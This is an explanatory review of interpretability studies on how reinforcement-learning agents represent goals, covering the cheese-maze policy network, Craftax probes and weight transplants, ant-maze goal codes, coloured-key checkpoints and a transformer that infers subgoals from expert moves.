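*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of 15 networks from this experiment. Each has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At every step the network receives a small colour image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving a mouse up, down, left or right, or leaving it in place. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200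 million steps.

The networks differ in where the cheese could be during training. For the first, it was always on the top-right square; for the second, anywhere in the top-right two-by-two block; and so on up to fifteen by fifteen. Langosco and colleagues found that a network trained with the cheese fixed in the corner went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Networks trained with larger regions did better on mazes with the cheese placed at random, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

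Abdel Sadek and colleagues later studied similar mazes, with the cheese usually in one corner. They report that training on randomly drawn mazes again produced goal misgeneralization. Training was more robust with methods that keep choosing mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, though these methods sometimes failed too.

Mini and colleagues chose the network trained with cheese in the five-by-five region. Going to the corner square was not enough even in training, because the cheese was often on another square of the region. But a mouse could collect full reward by heading for the region and then going to the cheese nearby. Training therefore rewarded locating the cheese precisely, but not crossing the maze to reach cheese elsewhere.

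### Predicting the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues tested the network outside its training conditions by running it once in each of 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They discarded mazes with the cheese inside the five-by-five region. They also discarded mazes where the cheese lay on the way to the corner, since a mouse would take the same path whichever goal it pursued. The remaining 5,239 mazes gave divergent episodes, in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at a "decision square".

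The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4 percent of the time. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, and tested it on mazes left out of the fitting. It used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
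- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Together these features predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy, removing somewhat more than a third of the errors. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. The next table shows the results when the researchers left one out.

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
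| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

The distance between cheese and corner contributes most. The other two, the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the decision square, are strongly correlated, so either can largely replace the other, and the small drops do not show that they are unimportant. Hand-edited mazes give better evidence about the number of steps. When Mini and colleagues lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the network became far less likely to send the mouse there. They are more cautious about the straight-line distance from the decision square.

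The researchers also ran the regression on the 13 networks with training regions from three by three to fifteen by fifteen. In all 13, success was less likely when the cheese was more steps away or farther from the corner. Success was less likely at greater straight-line distances to the cheese in only nine.

The results fit better with a network that responds to cheese more strongly the more the maze resembles its training mazes, where the cheese was always near the corner, than with one that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts each by the number of steps needed to reach it. Discounting would make the network less inclined to fetch cheese at the end of a long path, but straight-line distance should make no difference. The effect of the distance between cheese and corner is also hard to explain this way. In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the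 corner passes through the decision square. If the number of steps to the cheese is fixed, cheese further from the corner therefore tends to go with a longer walk to the corner. That should make the cheese more attractive by comparison, but the regression found the opposite.

The regression predicts whether the mouse reached the cheese, which can differ from whether it was pursuing the cheese. The network samples each move from the probabilities it computes, so a longer path offers more chances of a wrong turn, and in some mazes the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner. This randomness may explain some of the remaining errors and some of the apparent effect of path length.

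### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. About halfway through the maze network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose activity moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive around the position corresponding to the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

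This reading alone tells us little, because the cheese is a distinctive yellow patch in the input image and a probe on the raw pixels could presumably find it too. The researchers also picked the channels by eye, without a trained probe or an accuracy score.

Looking at channels one at a time can miss information spread across several of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected the first layer of one of the maze networks and saw no channel that responded specifically to the cheese. When they grouped image positions by their activations across all 64 channels of that layer, the cheese stood out.

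It is also unclear whether the 11 channels follow cheese as such or any yellow object. Channels for either would look identical in a maze where the cheese is the only yellow object. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a network trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this behaviour in a simpler environment and found that changing only the random seed used in training could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape.

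### Swapping the channels between mazes

Mini and colleagues therefore tested how the 11 channels affect the mouse's behaviour. They ran the network on one maze, replaced these channels' activity with their recorded activity from another maze, and let the later layers finish the computation. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a recording from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. A recording from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the network act as if the cheese had moved.

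They did this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. Recordings with a different cheese position changed the most likely action in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for recordings with the same position. The difference is good evidence that the network uses the cheese position in these channels. The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry other information.

The 40 percent figure can't be read as a success rate with a target of 100 percent, because the new position may lie along the same branch as the old one, leaving the right move unchanged. The mouse may also have been heading for the corner in both cases.

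A second measurement gave a weaker result. For every open square in 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much a swap changed the action probabilities on average, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

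The position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing these channels had 70 percent of the effect it had when the cheese was placed randomly. Mini and colleagues acknowledge this difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's position. They suggest they may have selected channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. The average also doesn't distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones, and a mouse's route can depend on its move at a single fork.

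### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

The researchers could also write a false cheese position into the network. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation. At other times it ignored that location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

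To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. Their score for a square t steps from the start is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the correct move a at square s. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the direct path, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value. If every step of a ten-step path had these probabilities, the mouse would walk it without a single pause or detour 1.3 percent of the time in the first case and 2.6 percent in the second. It could still arrive more often than that, since the score gives no credit for pausing or turning back on the way.

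Edits worked less well for squares further from the path between the starting square and the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find.

They also tried adding or subtracting whole patterns of activity. Let h_cheese be the layer's activations with the mouse at the start and the cheese present, and h_none the activations for the same maze without cheese. During the rest of the episode, the researchers replaced the activations h with

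h + α(h_cheese − h_none).

Subtracting the "cheese vector" (α = −1) made the network much less likely to choose the path to the cheese in a set of 100 mazes, while adding it (α = +1) changed little. In many mazes, but not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

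These results suggest that the vector encodes the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than a general tendency to seek cheese. A general tendency should carry over to mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and strengthening it should make the mouse go to cheese it would otherwise pass by. If the vector instead marks a position, adding it only repeats information already in the network.

### A location the mouse walks past

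The cheese-tracking channels thus indicate a target location that influences where the mouse goes but does not fully determine it. In one example, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those recorded in a maze where the cheese was near the top-right corner, and the mouse went to the indicated spot. When they used a recording with the cheese far from that corner, the mouse ignored the indicated spot. In most of their further examples with the cheese recorded at the bottom right, the mouse headed for the top right instead.

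If a researcher had decoded the cheese's position from channel 55 and concluded that the mouse was going to fetch it, they would have been right in most of the 5,239 test mazes, because the mouse usually reached the cheese. They would have been wrong in the rest, even with a perfectly accurate decoder. Mini and colleagues do not report whether the signal in these channels is weaker in mazes where the mouse does not reach the cheese. If it is, its strength might help to predict the mouse's choice; otherwise, the choice must depend on something else in the network.

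Trim and Grayston use individual mazes to illustrate the network's tendency to head for the corner. In a maze without cheese, the network moved the mouse up with a probability above 80 percent. In another, where the route to the corner began with a step to the left, it moved left with 96 percent probability, so it did not simply favor moving up. With the cheese at the bottom left, it moved right with 69 percent probability. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the output, showed that the cheese had only a slight effect on this decision.

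Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner might be a stopping point on the way to the cheese. To check, they put the mouse in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left. The network moved the mouse down with about 51 percent probability and left, towards the cheese, with less than 10 percent. This result counts against the idea, but it comes from one maze, and they do not measure how common any of these behaviours are.

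The pursued goal may be easier to find near the end of the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a project on the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to moving in a particular direction. These channels point the way to the cheese when it is in the five-by-five region, and often to the corner when it is elsewhere. Some components favour the move towards the cheese and others the move towards the corner. According to the project, the outcome depends on which move receives the larger total push.

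However, a channel for "left" reveals the pursued goal only to someone who knows which path leads left, because left can lead to the cheese at one fork and to the corner at the next. A probe trained on this layer could still score well above chance by learning that "up" and "right" usually lead to the corner. Researchers would need to balance the directions of the two paths across their test mazes to rule this out.

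A network with several possible targets may not have a separate set of channels for each. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a master's thesis about a maze agent that pursues several targets in sequence, reports that the network tends to reuse the same channels for different targets. A channel in such a network could show where the current target is without showing what it is. This ambiguity does not arise in the cheese network, which has only one kind of object to track.

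### When the layout selects the goal

Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals, with the context determining which one. Since the physics is the same in every maze, the context is the layout, including the mouse's current position. The layout therefore works much like a goal input, although nobody designed it as one. The goal can also change within an episode. In one maze they mapped square by square, the network directs the mouse to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the top right from the others.

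*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) describes this kind of dependence in agents trained in a simple environment, where the designers could specify some goals through an input but had to leave others open. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain which one an agent chose. They propose that subtle features of the environment determine the choice, which they call implicit goal conditioning. On this account, an agent's goal input may not be the only thing that determines what it pursues. The three distances in the mazes are an unusually clear example of such features, but predictions based on them are still wrong for 17.6 percent of outcomes.

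This dependence on layout rules out the crossed design described earlier for the pursued goal. Experimenters can pair any reward function with any layout, but they cannot choose which goal the network pursues in a given layout. The network has no memory, so the same image always produces the same activations and action probabilities. Researchers therefore cannot hold the maze and mouse position fixed and compare the network's activations when it pursues the cheese with those when it pursues the corner. A probe that separates the two goals across different mazes may have learned only how far the cheese is from the corner.

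The regression of Mini and colleagues can serve as an input baseline. A probe for the pursued goal should do better than 82.4 percent on the same mazes, or than the 84.1 percent they obtained with six distances. A stricter test would compare mazes that have nearly the same distances but in which the mouse makes different choices. A probe that still predicted the choice would have to be using something other than the distances, though perhaps another feature of the layout.

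Researchers can also get both goals in one layout by intervening on the network. Mini and colleagues constructed a "top-right vector" by taking the network's activations on a maze altered so that its open squares reached further into the top-right corner, and subtracting its activations on the original maze. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, while the image stayed the same. Researchers could then search later layers for activity that changes with the mouse's destination. They would have to check that their probe was not just detecting the added vector, for example by testing it on unmodified mazes where the mouse goes to the corner without the vector.

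It is unclear whether the top-right vector represents a goal. The two mazes used to compute it have different walls, so it may encode an open path to the corner rather than a tendency to go there. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. If the vector captured all of that priority, we would expect subtracting it to make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, but it did not.

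## Craftax, ant mazes and coloured keys: goals in the input or the weights

In the cheese maze, researchers could redirect the mouse by editing activations. In other agents, the difference between one goal and another lies in the input or the weights. A probe of the activations may score highly without revealing anything the agent inferred if the goal is in the input, and there may be nothing for the probe to find if the goal is in the weights. Examples include an agent in a survival game, simulated robots in mazes and a small network that collects coloured keys.

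### Craftax: goals that the observation already predicts

Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. An agent earns reward for achievements such as gathering resources, crafting tools and fighting monsters. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find and replace an agent's goal in this game. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that processes a buffer of past observations. It trained for a billion steps.

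The author trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict four candidates for its current goal:

- the next achievement for which it would earn reward
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square in view that it would interact with

These labels record what the agent did next, on the assumption that it was already pursuing that as a subgoal. They do not identify the agent's overall goal, because the reward function is the same in every episode.

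The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation. The game's rules help explain why. According to *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), an agent in Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based, needs wood, stone and a nearby table to craft a stone pickaxe, and it needs that pickaxe to collect iron. If the agent is standing beside a table with the right materials and no stone pickaxe, a probe can predict the next achievement from the view and the inventory.

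The form of the observation also helped the baseline. Craftax has a pixel version and a symbolic version, and *Craftax* (2024) remarks that pixels only add the problem of learning to interpret them. This agent received symbols, which a linear probe can use directly. A linear probe on pixels would probably have scored lower, and the same activations might then have looked like evidence of an internal goal.

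The author concludes that the activations contain no more information about goals than the observation does, and that the agent therefore does not appear to represent explicit goals. The second claim does not follow from the first. Processing an input can make its information easier to use but can never add to it, as *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) explains. An agent could work out from its observation that it should make a stone pickaxe next, store that conclusion and act on it. If the observation makes the conclusion obvious, probes on the observation and on the activations will score the same. The agent's memory of earlier observations could have given the activations an advantage, but it evidently added little that these probes could use.

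The author also added the probes' vectors to the activations, but the agent did not switch to other goals. Bush and colleagues steered an agent more successfully this way in Sokoban, where their probes had beaten the raw-board baseline. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. Steering made it solve the level by the long path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent for random vectors. When they steered the route of a box instead, the rates were 56 to 81 percent, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random vectors. So the method can work, at least in a different game and network. The Craftax write-up does not give the layers or strengths used, so the failure could mean either that the agent had no such goal to change or that the intervention missed it.

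### Changing the goal with a few thousand weights

The author had more success with the weights. The author fine-tuned copies of the trained agent for 50 million further steps, each on one of twelve new rewards: killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons, making torches or arrows, gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, and placing stone on water or on lava. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights.

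The author then copied only the weights that fine-tuning had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01 to 1 percent) was enough for the agent to earn as much under the new reward as the fully fine-tuned version.

The most-changed weights also depended on the task. Those for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. When the author repeated the fine-tuning for one reward with five random seeds, many of the same weights changed every time. By chance, two sets of 25,000 weights would share about 125, and five sets would almost certainly share none. When the author transplanted the weights for two rewards at once, the agent usually pursued both.

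The author interprets these results as evidence that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals rather than a general planner that could be given any goal. On this reading, fine-tuning on coal strengthens habits that help the agent gather coal. The author also did not find a common set of "goal weights" that could hold an arbitrary objective, and each reward has its own set.

The transplants do not show whether the agent plans. To make a torch, it has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table, which takes several steps in the right order. But the original agent also earned reward for making its first torch, so stronger versions of existing habits might be enough to explain the behaviour. A better test would block the usual way of getting coal and check whether the agent finds an unfamiliar one.

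The small number of changed weights is also weaker evidence of a compact goal than it seems, because it results partly from the training method, which penalises the absolute size of changes and so tends to concentrate them in a few weights. The transplant shows that these changes are enough to alter what the agent pursues, but not that the same weights held its original goal.

Still, the overlap between seeds suggests that a goal may be easier to read from weights than Rajcic and Søgaard found. They trained their networks separately, whereas the Craftax copies all started from the same agent, so a classifier given only the changes in the copies' weights might well recognise the reward.

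### Ant mazes: why every goal code contains the distance

Some agents receive their goal as an input. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant", that learn from recorded movements to reach any given place in a maze. Such a place can be described by the number of steps to it from each of a set of landmarks. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) aims for a goal code that keeps everything an optimal policy needs and discards the rest, and its method learns to approximate these distances.

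One could test how much distance information a goal code contains by training a probe to predict the distance to the goal. In a large ant maze, a multilayer probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on each of the raw two-dimensional goal, a random projection and the learned code. A simpler probe scored higher on a random projection than on the raw goal.

This is guaranteed because the maze never changes, so the goal's cell determines its distance from every other cell. Any code that distinguishes the cells therefore contains complete distance information. Suppose a researcher gave each tile of a nine-tile corridor an arbitrary symbol. After enough examples, a probe could learn that the symbol for the seventh tile means "three steps away" when the robot is on the fourth. The symbol only identifies the goal, and the probe learns the layout from the examples.

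Sakib and colleagues avoid this with min-plus decoding, which has nothing to train. Let φ_i(g) be the i-th number in the code for goal g, and d(a_i, s) the true distance between landmark a_i and the agent's state s. The decoded distance is

d̂(s, g) = min over i of [ d(a_i, s) + φ_i(g) ].

If the code contains true distances, each sum is the length of a route from the agent to the goal through one landmark. The smallest sum is the exact distance to the goal if a landmark lies on a shortest path. In the corridor, suppose the robot is on tile 4, the goal on tile 7, and the landmarks on tiles 1, 5 and 9. The code for the goal is then (6, 2, 2), and the sums are 3 + 6, 1 + 2 and 5 + 2. The smallest is 3, the correct distance. A random code such as (4, 8, 1) gives sums of 7, 9 and 6, so the decoded distance is 6. A trained probe could learn to correct this error, but min-plus decoding cannot.

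The rank correlation between decoded and true distances measures the quality of the decoding. It was 0.004 for a code of random numbers. But min-plus decoding works only if each number in the code is meant to be the distance from a known landmark. Shuffling the numbers in an exact code would lower the score, even though the information would remain. The method therefore could not be used on, say, the hidden layers of the Craftax agent.

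Sakib and colleagues also trained agents with different goal codes. The table shows how often the agents trained with one of the study's two learning algorithms reached the goal in the large ant maze.

| Goal input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact distances from landmarks | 30.0% |
| Learned code | 32.2% |
| Random numbers, fixed for each cell | 31.9% |
| Raw goal | 15.7% |

Because the random code did as well as the exact one, Sakib and colleagues conclude that these agents extract little more from the goal than its identity. The form of the code still matters, since agents with the raw goal succeeded only half as often. The multilayer probe did not reveal this difference, because it scored almost the same on the raw goal and the learned code.

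The agents might also have used the distances if their networks had made this easier. In a variant with cross-attention, the agent's current state determines which parts of the goal code receive most weight. Cross-attention raised success from 30.0 to 63.2 percent with exact distances, but only from 32.2 to 36.1 percent with the learned code. A goal input can thus contain information that one network uses and another does not, and a probe on the input would score the same in both cases.

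### Coloured keys: two rewards, identical observations

In a small project with coloured keys, the goal was in neither the input nor the activations. A researcher trained a network to navigate a four-by-four grid containing three keys and a moving obstacle. One key was always blue, one was always purple, and the third had some other colour. Under the "blue" reward, picking up the blue key earned nearly 1 and any other key earned 0.1. The "purple" reward favoured the purple key instead. Picking up any key ended the episode, as did hitting the obstacle, which carried a penalty of 1.

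The researcher switched between the two rewards every 15 rounds of data collection, or about 246,000 steps, and saved a checkpoint of the network at the end of each phase. By then the network usually picked up the correct key, with average returns mostly between 0.9 and 0.95. This held across ten random seeds, although performance sometimes dipped for a few phases.

Like the cheese network, this one has no memory, and its observation does not include the reward. Its activations h are therefore a function of the current observation o and the weights θ:

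h = f(o; θ).

θ is constant within a checkpoint, so for a given grid, the activations and move probabilities are the same whichever key the experimenter intends to reward. The grids also come from the same distribution under both rewards. Any probe trained to distinguish blue-reward episodes from purple-reward episodes will therefore score 50 percent. A checkpoint from the end of a blue phase will go for the blue key in both kinds of episode.

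A probe could use activations to tell a blue checkpoint from a purple one, but training changes the weights in many ways, so it could probably also tell two blue checkpoints apart. The repeated switching would let a researcher control for this by training the probe on checkpoints from early phases and testing it on later ones. If the probe still identified the colour, blue and purple checkpoints would differ consistently. Transplanting weights from a purple checkpoint into a blue one, as in Craftax, would then show which differences change the agent's choice of key.

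The project did not get that far. The researcher suggests that the quick switching is evidence of a modular goal representation, since the network at first needed more than one phase to reach a return of 0.9. The network must have kept something useful from phase to phase, but this could be its ability to move around and avoid the obstacle rather than a separate module for the goal.

The maze agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is also a memoryless network. It collects blue, green and red keys in a fixed order, so the image shows which one comes next. Linear probes identified the current target with 20.0 percent accuracy in the first layer and 99.3 percent in the third. A probe can read the target from the activations because the target changes while the weights stay the same. The post does not report a baseline on the raw image, but the low accuracy in the first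 layer suggests that later layers made the target easier to read.

Goals in the weights can also be studied through behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes for each pair, and fitted a score to every object so that

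P(the agent chooses A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)).

The scores predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. A checkpoint's goal may therefore reflect earlier rewards as well as the last one it trained on. In the coloured-key project, one could test this by taking a checkpoint from a purple phase, removing the purple key and seeing whether the network prefers blue to a colour it never trained to collect.

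### When a null result is informative

A probe's failure to beat the baseline is evidence against an internal goal only if the probe would have beaten it on an agent that had such a goal. In the coloured-key network, the probe is certain to fail, so we would learn nothing from its failure about how the network works. In Craftax, the probe can barely improve on the baseline. If the observation alone allows 95 percent accuracy and the evidence ceiling is 96 percent, even a perfectly readable goal can add only one percentage point. The author could have concentrated on moments when the observation doesn't determine the next goal, such as when wood and stone are equally close and the agent could use either.

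Equal scores can also hide a real contribution. Suppose the next item is equally likely to be wood, stone, coal or iron. The observation shows whether it is in the pair wood and stone or the pair coal and iron, and the activations show whether it is in the pair wood and coal or the pair stone and iron. Each probe scores 50 percent, but a probe that receives both inputs is always right. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes measuring

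H(goal | observation) − H(goal | observation, activations),

where H is the uncertainty that remains for the best probe of a given type. In this example the result is one bit, whereas subtracting one probe's score from the other's gives zero. The Craftax study compared separate probes, so it could have missed a contribution of this kind.

Another limit is that the Craftax probes were linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes nonlinear probes that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones in several languages. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering a concept at a language model's layer is also unlikely to work if a nonlinear decoder can read the concept there much better than a linear one. A nonlinear goal code could therefore cause both the probing and the steering failures in Craftax, so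 they are not fully independent evidence.

Steering can also work where a decoder fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines cases where a vector changed a language model's answers although standard decoders could not read the answer from the same layer. A two-layer probe recovered the answer in five of these cases and failed in another five. It appeared to succeed in six more, but a control task showed that those results came from the probe itself.

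More flexible probes also need more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that at the sample sizes used, linear probes detected the target in 69 of 72 tests, compared with 46 and 53 for two kinds of nonlinear probe. A researcher who switches to a nonlinear probe and still finds nothing may only have made the test weaker.

Untrained networks can also reach high linear probe scores, so Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) propose a further check in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They predict the activations from the probed property, which was a two-dimensional position in their simulation. The position explained about 20 percent of the variance in the activations of wide untrained networks. It explained 99 percent in a network trained to report the position with a penalty on large weights. A low score on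 this reverse test would not show that a goal is absent, since the network may encode it along a curve or alongside much other information.

The most useful addition to the Craftax study would be an agent known to need a stored goal. Researchers could train a copy of the agent with several possible rewards and show it which one applies at the first step only, so that it had to remember. They could then apply the same probes and steering vectors later in the episode. If these worked on the copy but failed on the original, the original's null result would be much stronger evidence that it stores no goal of that kind.

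## A sequence model that infers subgoals from unlabelled behaviour

The agents in the previous sections learned from reward, and those that had to infer a goal also did so mainly from reward. A network can also infer another agent's goal, rather than its own, by watching that agent act. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025) trained networks to predict the moves of experts that visit coloured cells in a set order. The data contained no rewards, and no labels for the order or the colour an expert was heading for.

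### Inferring a goal from actions

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the basic rule for such inference:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

Here the evidence about the goal comes from the expert's actions, rather than from the reward factors as in the task beliefs described earlier. Suppose an expert always takes a shortest path and chooses evenly among the moves that lie on one. Blue is four cells to its right, and green is two cells right and two up. A step to the right is certain if the expert wants blue and has a probability of one half if it wants green, so the step raises the probability of blue from 50 to 67 percent. A second step to the right raises it to 80 percent. A third rules out green, which is by then straight up. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses the term worst-case distinctiveness for the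 largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal, which in this example is two.

The rule works for another agent's actions but not for one's own. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. If an expert who knows the prize's location opens box 1, an observer can be certain that the prize is there. A model that imitates such experts but doesn't know the location has to pick a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as an expert's, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, although the odds are still even.

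The meaning of a decoded subgoal therefore depends on whose moves the sequence model is processing. During an expert's recorded episode, it is an estimate of the expert's subgoal. When the model generates its own moves, a few random early steps may determine the subgoal, and the decoded value would then describe what the model's later moves are directed toward.

Goals have emerged from this kind of training before. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network on gridworld agents that differed in which of four objects they preferred. The network summarised each agent's past behaviour in two numbers. Plotting these numbers showed which object each agent preferred, even when the network had learned only to predict the next move. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models similarly infer the goals of whoever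 wrote a text. But the gridworld agents had fixed preferences, whereas the experts in the 2025 study change subgoals several times per episode.

### Sixteen tasks made of four pairs

The grid is seven by seven cells, with four walls and eight coloured cells numbered 0 to 7. A task is a sequence of colours, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. The expert is a program that computes shortest paths. A six-layer transformer receives the expert's observations so far and learns to predict the expert's next action. Each observation shows the walls, the colours and the expert's position, but not which colours the expert has visited. The transformer must infer that from earlier observations.

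The subgoals are four fixed pairs of colours: 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. Each of the 16 training tasks is a sequence of three pairs. In these tasks, only two pairs can follow any given pair. After 0-1, for example, the expert goes on to 4-5 or 6-7.

After training the transformer, the researchers froze it and trained linear probes to predict the current subgoal at every time step. They probed the input to the first layer and the output of each of the six layers, and averaged the results over ten transformers trained from different random seeds. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to about 50 percent around the middle of the network.

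The researchers also probed each transformer at five stages of training, from 16,000 to 256,000 steps. In transformers trained for more than 100,000 steps, accuracy fell again in the layers close to the output. A well-trained network may drop the colour once it has worked out the direction, because its last layers have to produce a move. The last convolutional layer of the cheese network also contained many channels for directions.

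### How accurate the probes could have been

Each pair occurs equally often in the first, second and third position of the training tasks, so a random guess among the four pairs should be right about 25 percent of the time. The 30 percent accuracy in the lower layers is therefore barely better than chance, and 50 percent is twice chance.

The lowest probe uses only the current observation, so it is a rough input baseline. It is weak because a linear probe cannot combine the expert's position with a colour's position to detect that the two are close. Some of the rise to 50 percent could therefore come from the network computing which colour is nearest. A nonlinear probe on the observation would measure this, but the experiment did not include one, nor did it include an untrained transformer.

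Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. The researchers point out that the goal is hard to identify from the first moves, since a path to another colour may begin the same way. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a simulated pedestrian with 24 possible destinations. A near-optimal Bayesian observer named the right destination only 34.8 percent of the time halfway along the path, and 67.7 percent at nine tenths of it. This observer is only an approximate ceiling, as a neural network scored slightly higher at the halfway point.

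For the coloured grid, the list of tasks can be used to calculate a lower bound on how well an ideal observer would do. The table shows how often an observer who knew the list could name the current pair from the colours already visited, without using the direction of movement.

| The expert is walking to | Pairs still possible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The first colour of the first pair | 4 | 25% |
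| The first colour of the second or third pair | 2 | 50% |
| The second colour of any pair | 1 | 100% |

An episode consists of one walk of the first kind, two of the second and three of the third. If all six take equally long on average, the observer is right (25 + 2 × 50 + 3 × 100) / 6 = 71 percent of the time. Using the direction of movement could only raise this figure. If the researchers probed the transformer on its training tasks, uncertainty that no observer could remove explains at most 29 of the 50 percentage points of error. At least 21 points must come from the transformer or from the probe's inability to read it. Labelling the eight colours separately instead of the four pairs would lower chance to 12.5 percent but would not change this bound.

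The transformer could have reached 50 percent without inferring anything from the expert's direction, since by the same calculation a probe that could read only the last colour visited would score 71 percent. The best test would use the first walk of each episode, before the expert has visited any colour, because accuracy above 25 percent there would have to come from the expert's movements. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) shows an inferred goal distribution concentrating on the true goal as more of a demonstration becomes visible. A similar breakdown by time step would make the transformer's average accuracy much easier to interpret.

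### Controllers inside the network

The researchers also tested whether they could set the subgoal themselves. They inserted a controller in the middle of the frozen network, which replaces the activations e at each step with

ê = e + Ue,

where U is a matrix that depends on the subgoal. In a first version, they supplied the true subgoal and trained the matrices to make the network's predictions match the expert's actions. These controllers could then direct the network through longer tasks with new combinations of subgoals. They generally worked better in networks with more pretraining. The drop in probe accuracy near the output therefore does not mean that longer training destroyed the subgoal information, since the controllers act on an earlier layer.

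In the second version, the controllers had to be discovered without labels. A further network, the metacontroller, reads the frozen network's activations for a whole episode, including the part still to come, and so has access to where the expert ends up. At each step it proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers, and a switching unit outputs a value β between 0 and 1. The code in force is

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1},

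so the old code stays in place when β is 0 and the new one replaces it when β is 1. A decoder turns the code into the matrix U. Training rewards the metacontroller for improving the predictions of the expert's actions and, as in variBAD, uses a KL penalty to limit how much information the codes carry.

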